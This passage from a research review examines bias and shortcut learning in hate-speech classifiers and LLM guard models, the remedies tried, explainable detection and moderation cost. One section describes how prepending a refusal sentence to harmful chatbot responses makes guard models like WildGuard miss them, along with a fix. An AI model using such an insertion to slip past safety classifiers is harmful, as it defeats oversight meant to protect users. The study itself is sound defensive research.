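| Change to the training data | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 67.7 |
| Keep only the most ambiguous third | 53.0% | 66.0 |
| Delete identity terms | 21.7% | 67.0 |
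| Mask identity terms | 11.6% | 63.1 |
| Delete other spurious tokens | 54.2% | 65.8 |
| Mask other spurious tokens | 36.9% | 67.1 |

Some of the best evidence that identity terms cause false alarms comes from an experiment in which changing only those words reduced false alarms by almost three-quarters. Masking the other tokens barely helped, so the effect doesn't come from editing the text as such.

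The pattern was the same but weaker on the other platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli tested 12 combinations in which the training and test posts came from different platforms. On average, masking identity terms cut the false positive rate from 23.6% to 11.8% and lowered F1 by 2.0 points, while deleting them cut the rate to 17.2% and lowered F1 by 1.4 points. Masking lowered F1 in 11 of the 12 combinations.

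Ramponi and Tonelli don't report how much hate each classifier missed. But when F1 falls even though false alarms on posts with identity terms also fall, the classifier probably misses more hate. Otherwise, false alarms must have risen on posts without identity terms. Ramponi and Tonelli call the lower F1 a more realistic measure of what a fairer classifier can do, which seems right if the lost points came from lucky guesses based on a group's name. People targeted by the missed posts might still prefer the original classifier.

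### Penalties and adversarial correction

Other remedies leave the data alone and change what training rewards. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues used a penalty that teaches a classifier to interpret identity terms in context, according to Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*. A penalty of this kind can take the form

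total loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w)²

where φ(w) is the share of the score attributed to the identity term w, the sum covers the identity terms in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example, "Muslims are grieving" scored 0.60, and "Muslims" accounted for 0.35 of that. If the penalty reduced this share to zero and nothing else changed, the score would fall to 0.25 and the sentence would pass at a threshold of 0.5. But an attack on Muslims with the same score and attribution would also pass, because the penalty doesn't depend on the label. To flag the attack, the classifier has to learn during training to use other evidence in the text.

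Schäfer and colleagues tried to make BERT forget which group a comment mentions. They attached extra classifiers that predict the group from BERT's internal representation, and reversed the training signal that these send back to BERT. In simplified form, each update to BERT's weights θ is

θ ← θ − η (∂J_toxicity/∂θ − λ ∂J_identity/∂θ)

where η is the size of the step, the two J terms are the losses for predicting toxicity and identity, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The minus sign inside the brackets pushes BERT towards representations that are good for detecting toxicity and bad for identifying the group.

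On Civil Comments, F1 for toxicity was 0.64 before the correction and 0.63 or 0.64 after it, depending on the version. The researchers' adaptation of Ramponi and Tonelli's masking method scored only 0.55. That comparison is unfair to masking, because the adaptation masked 751 automatically chosen words, including "world" and "europe", whereas Ramponi and Tonelli's hand-checked list has about 40 identity terms.

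Schäfer and colleagues also removed all comments about religion from the training data and tested on comments about religion. The original model had an F1 of 0.57, and the versions that corrected for specific groups had 0.58 or 0.59. They take this as evidence of better generalisation, but they trained each model only once, and chance could easily produce a difference this small. On datasets from other sources, the corrected models did no better on average than the original. The correction may well not reduce accuracy, but there is little evidence that it improves detection.

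### Invariant learning and soft labels

Invariant learning looks for evidence that works equally well in different settings. If a group's name predicts toxicity strongly on one forum and weakly on another, it is a poor basis for a general rule. The version that Adragna and colleagues tested in 2020 minimises

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²]

where the sum runs over the training settings e, Rₑ is the average loss in a setting and Φ is the model. The multiplier w is fixed at 1, and the second term penalises the model if rescaling its output would improve it in any one setting.

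Adragna and colleagues built two training sets from Civil Comments in which mention of a group matched the toxic label 80% and 90% of the time. In the test set, it matched only 10% of the time. For comments about Black people, ordinary training gave 85.3% accuracy on comments like the training data and 48.2% on the test set. Invariant learning lowered the first figure to 80.6% and raised the second to 58.1%. Results were similar for comments about Muslims and LGBTQ people, but for comments about neurodivergent people, accuracy on the test set did not improve.

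Weakening the shortcut reduced the errors only slightly. Half of the test comments were toxic, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a model completely free of the shortcut could reach about 80%. They found that the model had learned to use the length of the comment. Invariant learning could not rule this feature out because it can only exclude spurious features whose link to the label varies between the available training sets, and length predicted toxicity about equally well in both.

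Cheng and colleagues used soft labels, which train a classifier towards a number between 0 and 1 instead of a single verdict. For example, if two of three equally weighted annotators call a response toxic, its soft label is 0.67. A second network sets each annotator's weight for each text, adjusting the weights to improve the classifier's performance on its worst group in a set of 1,000 reliably labelled examples. Each group consists of texts with the same topic and true label, such as toxic responses about one subject.

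On chatbot responses, accuracy in the worst group was 59.6% with majority labels, 62.6% with ordinary soft labels and 77.8% with the new method. Average accuracy rose from 79.2% with majority labels to 89.8% with the new method. Training on majority labels with the same focus on the worst group reached only 62.3%, which suggests that much of the gain came from the labels. The original motivation was to make the classifier less dependent on phrases such as "I must remind you that", but it isn't clear that this happened, because better labels would raise accuracy whether or not there was a shortcut.

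The worst group contains either only toxic or only harmless responses, so its errors are either all misses or all false alarms. The results don't show which, and the worst group could differ between methods.

### Subtracting words from a guard model's score

The correction that Tasawong and colleagues applied to WildGuard requires no training. It is called counterfactual inference, and the corrected score is

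f_corrected(X) = f(X) − α λ f(shuffled X)

where f is the model's raw score, λ depends on how many words in the prompt are typical of the chosen label, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Correcting at full strength for words typical of harmful prompts lowered recall more than it raised precision. Milder corrections had a much better trade-off. Raising the correction strength α from 0 to 0.2 increased precision by 1.2 points and reduced recall by 0.6, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 increased precision by 1.1 points and reduced recall by 2.8. F1 rose from 79.6 to 80.8 at an α of 0.6 and then levelled off, though moving the decision threshold might have produced the same gain.

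### Switching off parts of a guard model

Feng and colleagues studied a shortcut that makes classifiers miss harmful text rather than flag harmless text. They added a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the start of harmful chatbot responses and left the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences, and at least one of them changed WildGuard's classification from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the responses. That is more than half of the responses it had originally caught. With three control sentences, one of them about the capital of France, the figure was only 0.7%.

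To remove the shortcut, Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for it. They added a switch to every attention head and every neuron in certain layers, then trained the switches without changing the model's weights. The parts left on had to reproduce the model's normal classifications, while the parts turned off had to reproduce the mistaken ones. The researchers then permanently disabled the parts that had been turned off, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the model.

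Across seven guard models, the average share of harmful responses for which a refusal changed the verdict fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The switches were trained only on refusals at the start of a response, but the share also fell for refusals in the middle (from 7.7% to 2.3%) and at the end (from 12.2% to 2.8%). This supports the idea that the same parts of a model produce the error wherever the refusal appears.

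The models also caught more of the harmful responses that had no refusal inserted. Average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, while F1 was almost unchanged (75.3 before and 75.0 after). Feng and colleagues describe normal performance as broadly preserved. The table gives a more exact account, using counts calculated from the published recall and F1 and the test set's 282 harmful and 1,406 harmless responses.

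| Guard model | Harmful caught before | Harmful caught after | Harmless flagged before | Harmless flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 190 | 203 | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 209 | 216 | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 213 | 220 | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 181 | 218 | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 176 | 218 | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 216 | 207 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 229 | 232 | 69 | 72 |
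| All seven | 1,414 | 1,514 | 366 | 566 |

The seven models together caught 100 more harmful responses and raised 200 more false alarms. Most of them became stricter, which by itself would make it harder for an inserted refusal to change a verdict. Strictness can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen3Guard 0.6B became slightly less likely to flag responses overall and its vulnerability still fell from 8.9% to 0.4%. But it may explain some of the apparent improvement in the Llama Guard models, which became much stricter.

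### A guard model that reconstructs the text

Standard guard models train only to predict the verdict, whereas LLaDA-Guard, the model introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, has to account for the text itself. It builds on a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. To judge a text, LLaDA-Guard hides some of its words and predicts them twice, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is

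s = log p(hidden words | visible text, unsafe) − log p(hidden words | visible text, safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. One alarming word should matter less because it is only one of many words to explain. By default, the model averages over three random selections of hidden words, so each classification takes six predictions.

LLaDA-Guard is the clearest case of a guard model with fewer false alarms and no overall loss of detection. It flagged 12.1% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, compared with 23.0% for WildGuard. The two had almost the same average F1 on the mixed benchmarks (84.9 for LLaDA-Guard and 84.8 for WildGuard), although LLaDA-Guard's F1 was lower on XSTest (88.8, compared with 94.6).

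LLaDA-Guard was also better than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard at judging a response separately from its prompt. Pairing the same safe responses with unsafe prompts instead of safe ones raised the share flagged by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard were hardly affected because they use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which is a much simpler fix.

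To test whether reconstruction was responsible for the results, the researchers had the same trained model predict the verdict directly. Its F1 was about four points lower on average. However, the model had been trained to reconstruct text, which put it at a disadvantage in predicting verdicts directly. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of the original model on the same 40,000 examples to give verdicts directly.

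### Why fewer false alarms usually cost detection

The trade-off recurs because the words are real evidence in the data. The earlier example of 10,000 comments shows how this works if we express scores as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that separate pieces of evidence add up. The base rate of 10% gives a score of −2.2. The cue word adds 4.5, and its absence subtracts 2.3. Let e be everything else the classifier has noticed, such as tone or stereotype:

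- score with the word = −2.2 + 4.5 + e
- score without the word = −2.2 − 2.3 + e

If the word's influence is removed and e stays the same, the score of every comment with the word falls by 4.5 and the score of every comment without it rises by 2.3. The order of comments within each group doesn't change. For comments with the word, this is equivalent to raising the threshold, so there are fewer false alarms and more misses. The classifier also catches more subtle harm in comments without the word, but flags more harmless ones, as it would if the threshold for that group were lowered.

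Real classifiers don't add evidence this neatly, but the additive model fits the results for guard models. Correcting WildGuard for words typical of harmful prompts raised its precision but lowered its recall. Weakening the influence of signs of harmlessness, whether safe-sounding words or refusals, generally raised recall and lowered precision.

To reduce both kinds of error, a classifier has to get better at using evidence other than single words. The theory of gradient starvation predicts that it will if it is retrained without the shortcut, as Shah and colleagues' networks did on artificial data. But when Ramponi and Tonelli retrained BERT this way on real posts, F1 fell. The remaining evidence in such posts may be too varied or too subtle to learn from the available examples. The next easiest feature to learn may also be spurious, as it was when Adragna and colleagues' model came to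 rely on comment length.

The way researchers measure success also makes the trade-off look worse than it is. Relying on single words raises a classifier's score when the test set comes from the same source as the training data, or when the annotators who labeled the test set reacted to the same words.

### Whether any remedy helped with implicit harm

Most of these experiments can't answer this question because they don't report results for implicit harm separately. Feng et al. and *Safety Reconstructed* used general safety benchmarks. Ramponi and Tonelli reported a single F1 score covering both slurs and subtle stereotypes.

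The most direct test is in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, which used the 3,000 hand-written sentences that include the insult about French people and cheese. Only 300 of the sentences are toxic, and hardly any of those contain swear words. Debiased training worked better than ordinary training, though still poorly, while filtering brought no improvement. One would expect this if swear words had kept the classifier from learning subtler signs of toxicity, since debiased training pushes it to learn them. The researchers suggest that the difference may also arise because the filtered classifiers had only a third of the training data.

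Adding subtle harmful examples with correct labels has had larger effects. A classifier trained with Han and Tsvetkov's corrected labels caught most veiled posts but also raised some extra false alarms. Training on ToxiGen raised HateBERT's AUC on human-written text, and because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, a threshold change can't explain the gain. But ToxiGen also balances toxic and benign statements about each group, which weakens the link between identity terms and toxicity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this balance from the effect of the subtle examples.

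## What finer-grained, explainable detectors need

Better training data can help a classifier catch more subtle harm, but a single score doesn't explain the verdict. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" a harm score of 0.4. A moderator can't tell whether the classifier missed the insinuation about women, detected it but scored it as mild, or responded only to the word "women".

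### Six outputs for one sentence

A more useful detector would identify the target, the implied claim, the kind of harm, how the text uses any offensive words, the rule it breaks and how uncertain the verdict is. The table gives one plausible set of answers for the sentence about hiring, with a short assessment of how well detectors can produce each one.

| Output | Answer for this sentence | Evidence so far |
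|---|---|---|
| Target | Women who apply for jobs | Labelled data exist, benefit for the verdict unproven |
| Implied claim | Women candidates are less qualified | Possible, but often wrong or incomplete |
| Kind of harm | Demeaning stereotype, no threat | Possible, though models and people disagree on borderline cases |
| Offensive words | None, and the writer asserts the sentence rather than quoting it | Poor results on reclaimed slurs |
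| Rule broken | Possibly a ban on demeaning people for a personal characteristic | Possible, but the cited rule may not be the real reason |
| Uncertainty | High, since many readers would see an ordinary opinion about hiring | Mostly a proposal |

The possible rule is Llama Guard 3's hate category, which *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes as covering content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". It takes judgement to decide whether an insinuation about job candidates demeans them in this sense, which is one reason the uncertainty is high.

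Separate outputs make a detector easier to test, because a small edit should change some outputs and not others. If "women" becomes "my old classmates", the target is no longer a protected group, so the rule doesn't apply. If the writer adds "said my boss, so I resigned", the target and the implied claim stay the same, but the writer is now reporting the remark rather than making it.

The outputs would also help explain why a detector missed a harmful text. A detector that names the right target but finds no implied claim probably lacks knowledge or context. One that gets both right and still passes the text may have a badly placed threshold or a lenient policy. These explanations hold only if the outputs help determine the verdict, because a model could describe the sentence accurately and still base its verdict on the word "women".

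### Datasets with targets, claims and marked words

*Social Bias Frames* (2019) was an early attempt to collect labels of this kind. Its annotators recorded whether a post was offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, which group the post targeted and what it implied about that group. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the data, *social_bias_frames*, lists 147,139 examples and illustrates an implied claim with the sentence about hiring.

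*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses a different form of explanation. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the target community and marked the words they had based their decision on. These words are called rationales. The dataset has 20,000 posts, according to *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

Rationales suit explicit abuse, where an annotator can point to a slur. They are less useful for the sentence about hiring, because it implies that women are less qualified without saying so. Marking "lower our standards" and "women" would locate the insinuation without explaining it. Explaining implicit harm therefore requires something like the written claims in *Social Bias Frames*.

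More detailed labels also give annotators more to disagree about. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier trained to attend to the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked. Its predictions differed from the dataset's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and considered 335 of the labels doubtful, or 17% of the test set. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive" was inconsistent.

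The researchers reviewed only the posts on which the classifier and the labels disagreed, so they could not find bad labels that the classifier had learned to reproduce. The classifier may also have been wrong on posts with doubtful labels. Even so, if one label in six is doubtful with only three classes, labels for implied claims and broken rules will need careful checking.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

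Training a classifier to highlight the words that people would highlight makes its explanations more convincing. It doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to what determined the verdict. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that explain their predictions, provides two common measures of faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the set of words the explanation picks out, and f is the model's score for the verdict it gave. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should lower the score a lot. It also has low sufficiency, despite the name, because keeping only those words should preserve most of the score.

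In the earlier example, "Muslims are grieving" scored 0.60, with 0.30 for "Muslims" without "grieving" and 0.15 for "grieving" without "Muslims". An explanation that picks out "Muslims" has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. For "grieving", the two values are reversed. "Muslims" is therefore the more faithful one-word explanation by both measures. A moderator might be more convinced by an explanation that the sentence mocks people's grief, but that would misdescribe how the classifier reached its score.

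A small experiment in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) shows that clear explanations are not always informative. Annotators read 48 comments with word-level explanations of a model's predictions. They rated how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers then compared the bias ratings with the change in each prediction when they swapped the racial group in the comment.

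The method rated most interpretable, at 3.2 out of 5, produced bias ratings that barely matched the real effect (a correlation of 0.12). Explanations based on the model's attention were rated least interpretable, at 2.3, but had a correlation of 0.40. With only 48 comments and six annotators, the exact figures could easily change, but the result is still a good reason not to judge explanations by asking people whether they like them.

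### What word-level explanations are good for

In the main part of the same study, Wang and colleagues tested whether word-level explanations can be used to detect biased predictions, select the fairest of several models and make a model fairer during training. They compared 16 versions of common explanation methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models, using comments about race, gender and religion.

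To detect biased predictions, researchers measured how much of each prediction an explanation attributed to the identity term, and correlated this with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the group. On comments about race, the best explanation method had a correlation of 0.66 for BERT and 0.32 for the language model Qwen3-4B. Several other methods had correlations close to zero. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so even the best method would miss many biased predictions on Qwen3-4B.

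The best method for BERT was a form of occlusion, which removes each word in turn and measures how the score changes. Removing an identity term and replacing it unsurprisingly have related effects. A developer with a list of identity terms could swap them instead, which takes fewer runs of the model than removing every word. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Explanations might be more useful when the list is incomplete. With only a few pronouns on the list, explanations revealed gender bias almost as well as with the full list of 222 words for each gender.

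Asking a language model to spot the bias was less reliable than using a simple explanation method. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and swapping the group changed those predictions less than it changed the others. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better but was still less reliable than the explanation method.

The most faithful explanations were not the best at detecting bias. The DecompX method had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on BERT, but its correlation with bias was only 0.40. The version of occlusion with the correlation of 0.66 had one of the lowest comprehensiveness values. Wang and colleagues point out that the faithfulness measures cover all the words in an explanation, whereas their bias test depends only on the identity term. Developers should therefore test an explanation method on the task they will use it for.

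Explanations failed as a way to select models. The researchers used them to rank candidate models by how much each relied on identity terms in a set of validation comments. Swapping the groups in those comments and directly measuring how predictions changed gave a more reliable ranking, usually with less computation.

Training gave better but mixed results. The researchers penalised the model for relying on identity terms, much as Kennedy and colleagues had done in 2020, and chose the penalty's strength by its effect on both accuracy and fairness. With integrated gradients, the gap in false negative rates between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version tuned to reduce it.

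None of these tests measured implicit harm separately, and a word-level explanation can't show what a text implies. It can show that no words strongly influenced the classifier, as with the missed comments in Dhara and Sheth's study, where the attributions were weak and scattered. Dhara and Sheth recommend using such explanations to diagnose errors and support human reviewers rather than to improve accuracy.

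### Guard models that write out their reasoning

Guard models such as GuardReasoner write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In principle, this reasoning could name the target, spell out the implied claim and cite the rule. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether it makes the verdict more accurate.

Na trained the same small Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, once to produce reasoning and a verdict, and once to produce only a verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. On an older model, T5, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.0 to 73.0, although Na gives this result less weight because T5 may have had trouble generating long texts.

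Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million weights that gives only a verdict. Its F1 was 82.90, compared with 82.05 and 82.50 for the GuardReasoner models with about one billion and three billion weights. LeanGuard needs roughly a hundredth of the computation. The Llama experiment is better evidence that the reasoning itself added nothing, because LeanGuard also differs from GuardReasoner in building on a newer kind of pretrained model.

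LeanGuard's advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while the smaller GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. If 3% of messages were harmful, about 58% of LeanGuard's flags would be correct at those rates, compared with 24% of GuardReasoner's. Na attributes the gap to GuardReasoner's scores, which are nearly always close to certainty after it writes an argument for one side. This leaves little basis for ranking texts.

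The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reaches its verdict. When Na had GuardReasoner generate new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on only 5% of them. A probe of the model's internal activations predicted harm with about the same confidence near the start of the reasoning as at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is largely set before the model writes its reasoning, and that the reasoning justifies it afterward.

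The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but incomplete, because a model that came up with the same sound argument every time would also keep its verdict. A more direct test would be to edit the argument, for example by replacing its account of the user's intent, and check whether the verdict changes to match.

Na also allows that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. A single linear measure of the texts' internal representations separated harmful texts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.926, which left little for reasoning to add. Na suggests that reasoning should help more when a policy has several steps or its rules interact. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) extends the finding to guard models that also read images. A guard that gave only a verdict again matched one that reasoned. Neither study tested implicit harm separately.

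Writing out an argument also doesn't stop a classifier from using shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues showed when they tested GuardReasoner with inserted refusals. So far, experiments don't support the idea that written reasoning makes verdicts on standard benchmarks more accurate, and its value as an explanation is unproven.

### Guard models that read a written policy

A rule number is easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning. *LPG* (2026) describes a guard model that reads a numbered policy, works out what the user wants, examines the relevant rules and then gives an answer such as "unsafe, policy 3". The paper reports that working out intent before considering the rules was more robust than mixing the two steps.

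*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) present guard models that read a policy supplied by the operator. Both models can give a quick verdict or write out their reasoning. Nemotron's developers intend the fast mode for filtering and the reasoning mode for audits. This is a sensible way to save computation, but an auditor who turns on reasoning for a text that the fast mode has already blocked gets an explanation of a second decision, and the original block may have had a different cause.

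In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report the best test of whether models can apply a real platform's rules. They collected and hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and gave several models a policy of about 3,000 words. The policy combined Bluesky's published guidelines with detailed rules from the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. The table shows the results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The models used this policy except where noted.

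| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

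Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, guard models built from Llama 4 and Mistral, both did much worse than those general models. Llama Guard 4 improved when given Bluesky's policy but remained far behind Llama 4. Specialised training seems to have made it less able to follow a different set of rules.

The comparison with Bluesky's own moderation is less clear. Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, so the recall figures depend on about 27 posts, and a difference of 0.09 amounts to two or three posts. Bluesky's system missed most of the harmful posts but flagged no harmless ones, while nearly half of Gemini 3.5's flags were wrong. A platform might reasonably prefer either. The labels also mostly cover sexual images, gore, rudeness and threats, so the benchmark tests little subtle hate.

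Adding detailed rules to short definitions of each label roughly halved the number of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving the models examples of past decisions instead of rules worked about as well for the best model, but Gemma 4 processed only 10 posts a minute with the examples, compared with 49 with the full written policy.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to quote the rules that supported their decisions. Gemma 4 left half of the 177 rules uncited, though many of these may not have been relevant to the posts. Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen3.5, usually cited similar rules when they gave the same verdict, and much less similar ones when they disagreed. For example, Gemma 4 called a crude insult to Christ and the reader intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen3.5 called it rude.

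Two of the researchers then judged which model had better supported its decision in such cases, and they barely agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.25). This shows that models can connect a post to a rule, but people may not agree that it is the right rule. The result also doesn't show that the cited rule determined the verdict. Testing that would require removing the rule from the policy and seeing whether the verdict changed.

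### Slurs that are used with pride

Detectors also need to recognise how an offensive word is used in a sentence. Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify than quoted insults because the words alone may not show whether the writer is being hostile or affectionate.

Chance and Chang tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled the posts. The systems agreed with these annotators at close to chance level, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

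WildGuard's result is partly due to the task, because its developers designed it for requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. The annotators also had an advantage, because the researchers told them to assume that the writer belonged to the group. Moderation systems usually lack that information, and reasoning about the text can't fully replace it.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and hurt others. Adding a sentence that allowed reclaimed language raised ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to a general fall in the model's scores rather than a better ability to tell the two uses apart. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model may also have become slightly better at telling them apart.

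The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. Models began to repeat words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and stopped mentioning details such as a writer's affectionate tone. Some repetition is natural when a model has to apply a definition. The loss of detail is more worrying, because a moderator learns very little about the post from an explanation that restates the definition.

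### Background knowledge for implicit misogyny

If a detector misses an implied claim because it lacks knowledge, looking up the missing facts should help. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model in *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026). For each misogynistic text, they retrieved passages from Wikipedia, two academic books on misogyny, or a slang dictionary and added them to the prompt.

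Retrieval made some explanations much better. The writer of one English post asked why "roasties" wear a mask of makeup. Without retrieval, the model explained "roasties" as something that women wear. With the dictionary entry, it correctly identified the word as an insult for women.

Adding background text reduced missed detections in Italian but increased them in English. On 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, the model missed 10.9% when given the comment and the news article's headline, and 7.7% when also given passages from the books. On 2,344 English texts, the share missed rose from 3.4% to 27.7% with the books and to 19.4% with the slang dictionary. The English texts contain more slurs and explicit jokes, so they need less background knowledge, and irrelevant passages may have distracted the model.

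Even the Italian improvement is uncertain because every text in both datasets is misogynistic, so a model that flagged everything would miss none of them. Without harmless comments about the same people and events, the experiment can't show whether the model understood the texts better or just flagged more of them.

The evidence on the explanations is stronger. Two of the researchers compared them without knowing which system had written which. Up to three explanations with retrieval competed against one without it, so counting total wins favours retrieval. A fairer measure is how often the researchers preferred each explanation when it was available. In Italian, they preferred explanations that used the books 41% of the time and those without retrieval 22% of the time. In English, the difference was smaller, at 54% and 46%.

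The researchers also scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for how well it fitted the text and the retrieved evidence. They call this faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation is correct, not whether it reflects how the model reached its verdict. The average in Italian was 0.59 without retrieval and 0.93 with the books, so many explanations were still incomplete or wrong even with retrieval. Some retrieved passages shared a word with the comment but were unrelated to its meaning, so retrieval can also rely on surface words.

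### Three types of implicit hate

Looking up background knowledge for every text is slow and can make detection worse. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces FAID, a system that first sorts texts by the information a reader would need to understand them. "Shallow" texts are clear from their wording, such as a remark that a man got a job only because he is Black. "Targeted" texts refer indirectly to a person or event. One example calls the Atlantic a big cup of bubble tea, alluding to enslaved people thrown overboard. "Context-dependent" texts, such as a comment on how "brave" a woman is to wear something, can be sincere or mocking.

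A small classifier based on BERT sorts the texts and classifies the shallow ones itself. For targeted texts, GPT-4 writes an explanation of the references, and a second small classifier takes both the text and the explanation as input. For context-dependent texts, GPT-4 does the classification using guidelines that the system has revised after its mistakes on training examples.

The researchers also tried each method on the other types. The table shows accuracy on one English dataset, with FAID's choice for each type in bold.

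| Type of text | Small classifier | Small classifier with GPT-4's explanation | GPT-4 with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | **81.6%** | 75.2% | 88.8% |
| Targeted | 66.6% | **84.5%** | 81.6% |
| Context-dependent | 66.2% | 71.3% | **80.9%** |

The small classifier was about 15 percentage points less accurate on the two harder types than on shallow texts, which supports the idea that classifying the harder types requires information missing from the wording. GPT-4 with guidelines was nearly as accurate on targeted texts as FAID's chosen method and more accurate on shallow ones. Using GPT-4 with guidelines for every text would have been more accurate overall unless targeted texts outnumbered shallow ones by more than about two and a half to one. The main benefit of sorting the texts is therefore that it saves time and calls to a large model. FAID needs about 0.7 calls per text and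 takes 1.8 seconds on this dataset, compared with 2.5 calls and 6.4 seconds for a rival system of similar accuracy.

The method for targeted texts also has an advantage that it might not have in practice, because it trains on the test texts themselves, using its own predictions in place of the correct labels. A moderation service would have to collect a large batch of posts before it could do the same.

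FAID still makes mistakes that seem to come from relying on surface words. It flagged a Chinese comment that praised a video game player in aggressive language, and it did not flag "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", a veiled reference to persecution. The researchers attribute these errors to the harsh words in the first text and the pleasant ones in the second. This is plausible, but they did not test it by replacing those words and checking whether the classifications changed.

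### Uncertainty, cost and human review

A detector should distinguish text whose meaning is unclear from text that people are known to disagree about. More context might resolve the first kind of doubt, but the second requires a policy decision. Existing scores don't reliably indicate either. Chance and Chang compared OpenAI's moderation scores with the share of annotators who considered each use of a slur derogatory. Many reclaimed uses scored high for harassment or hate, and many derogatory uses scored close to zero for hate. The comparison is imperfect because the scores measure something slightly different from what the annotators were asked.

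Soft labels are one way to train a classifier to predict disagreement, and Schwartz and Stanovsky have proposed that models abstain when they lack context. Seeing such information may or may not help moderators make better decisions. Crescenzi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and colleagues in which structured explanations made moderators faster. That speed is useful, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict could also lead a moderator to approve it more quickly.

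Cost limits how many texts a platform can analyze this way. Running Gemini 3.5 with the most detailed instructions on Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents per post. At Perspective's peak load of 500 million requests a day, that would come to about $6 million a day. Shorter posts and bulk prices would reduce this, but analyzing every message in detail would still be too expensive for most platforms.

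Na suggests using a fast classifier for every text and generating an explanation only when someone asks for one. An explanation written by a different model may be useful to a reviewer, but it may not describe how the classifier reached its result. To find out, an operator would have to change words in the text and run the same classifier again.

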